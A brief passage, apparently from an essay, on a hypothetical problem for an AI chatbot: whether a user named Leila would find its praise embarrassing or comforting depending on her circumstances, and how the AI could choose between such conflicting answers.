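The combination would still have the problem of Marta's two advisers. Leila might find the chatbot's praise embarrassing after a month with her friend, but a harmless comfort after a month alone with her accounts. The AI would need a reason to trust one answer more than the other.
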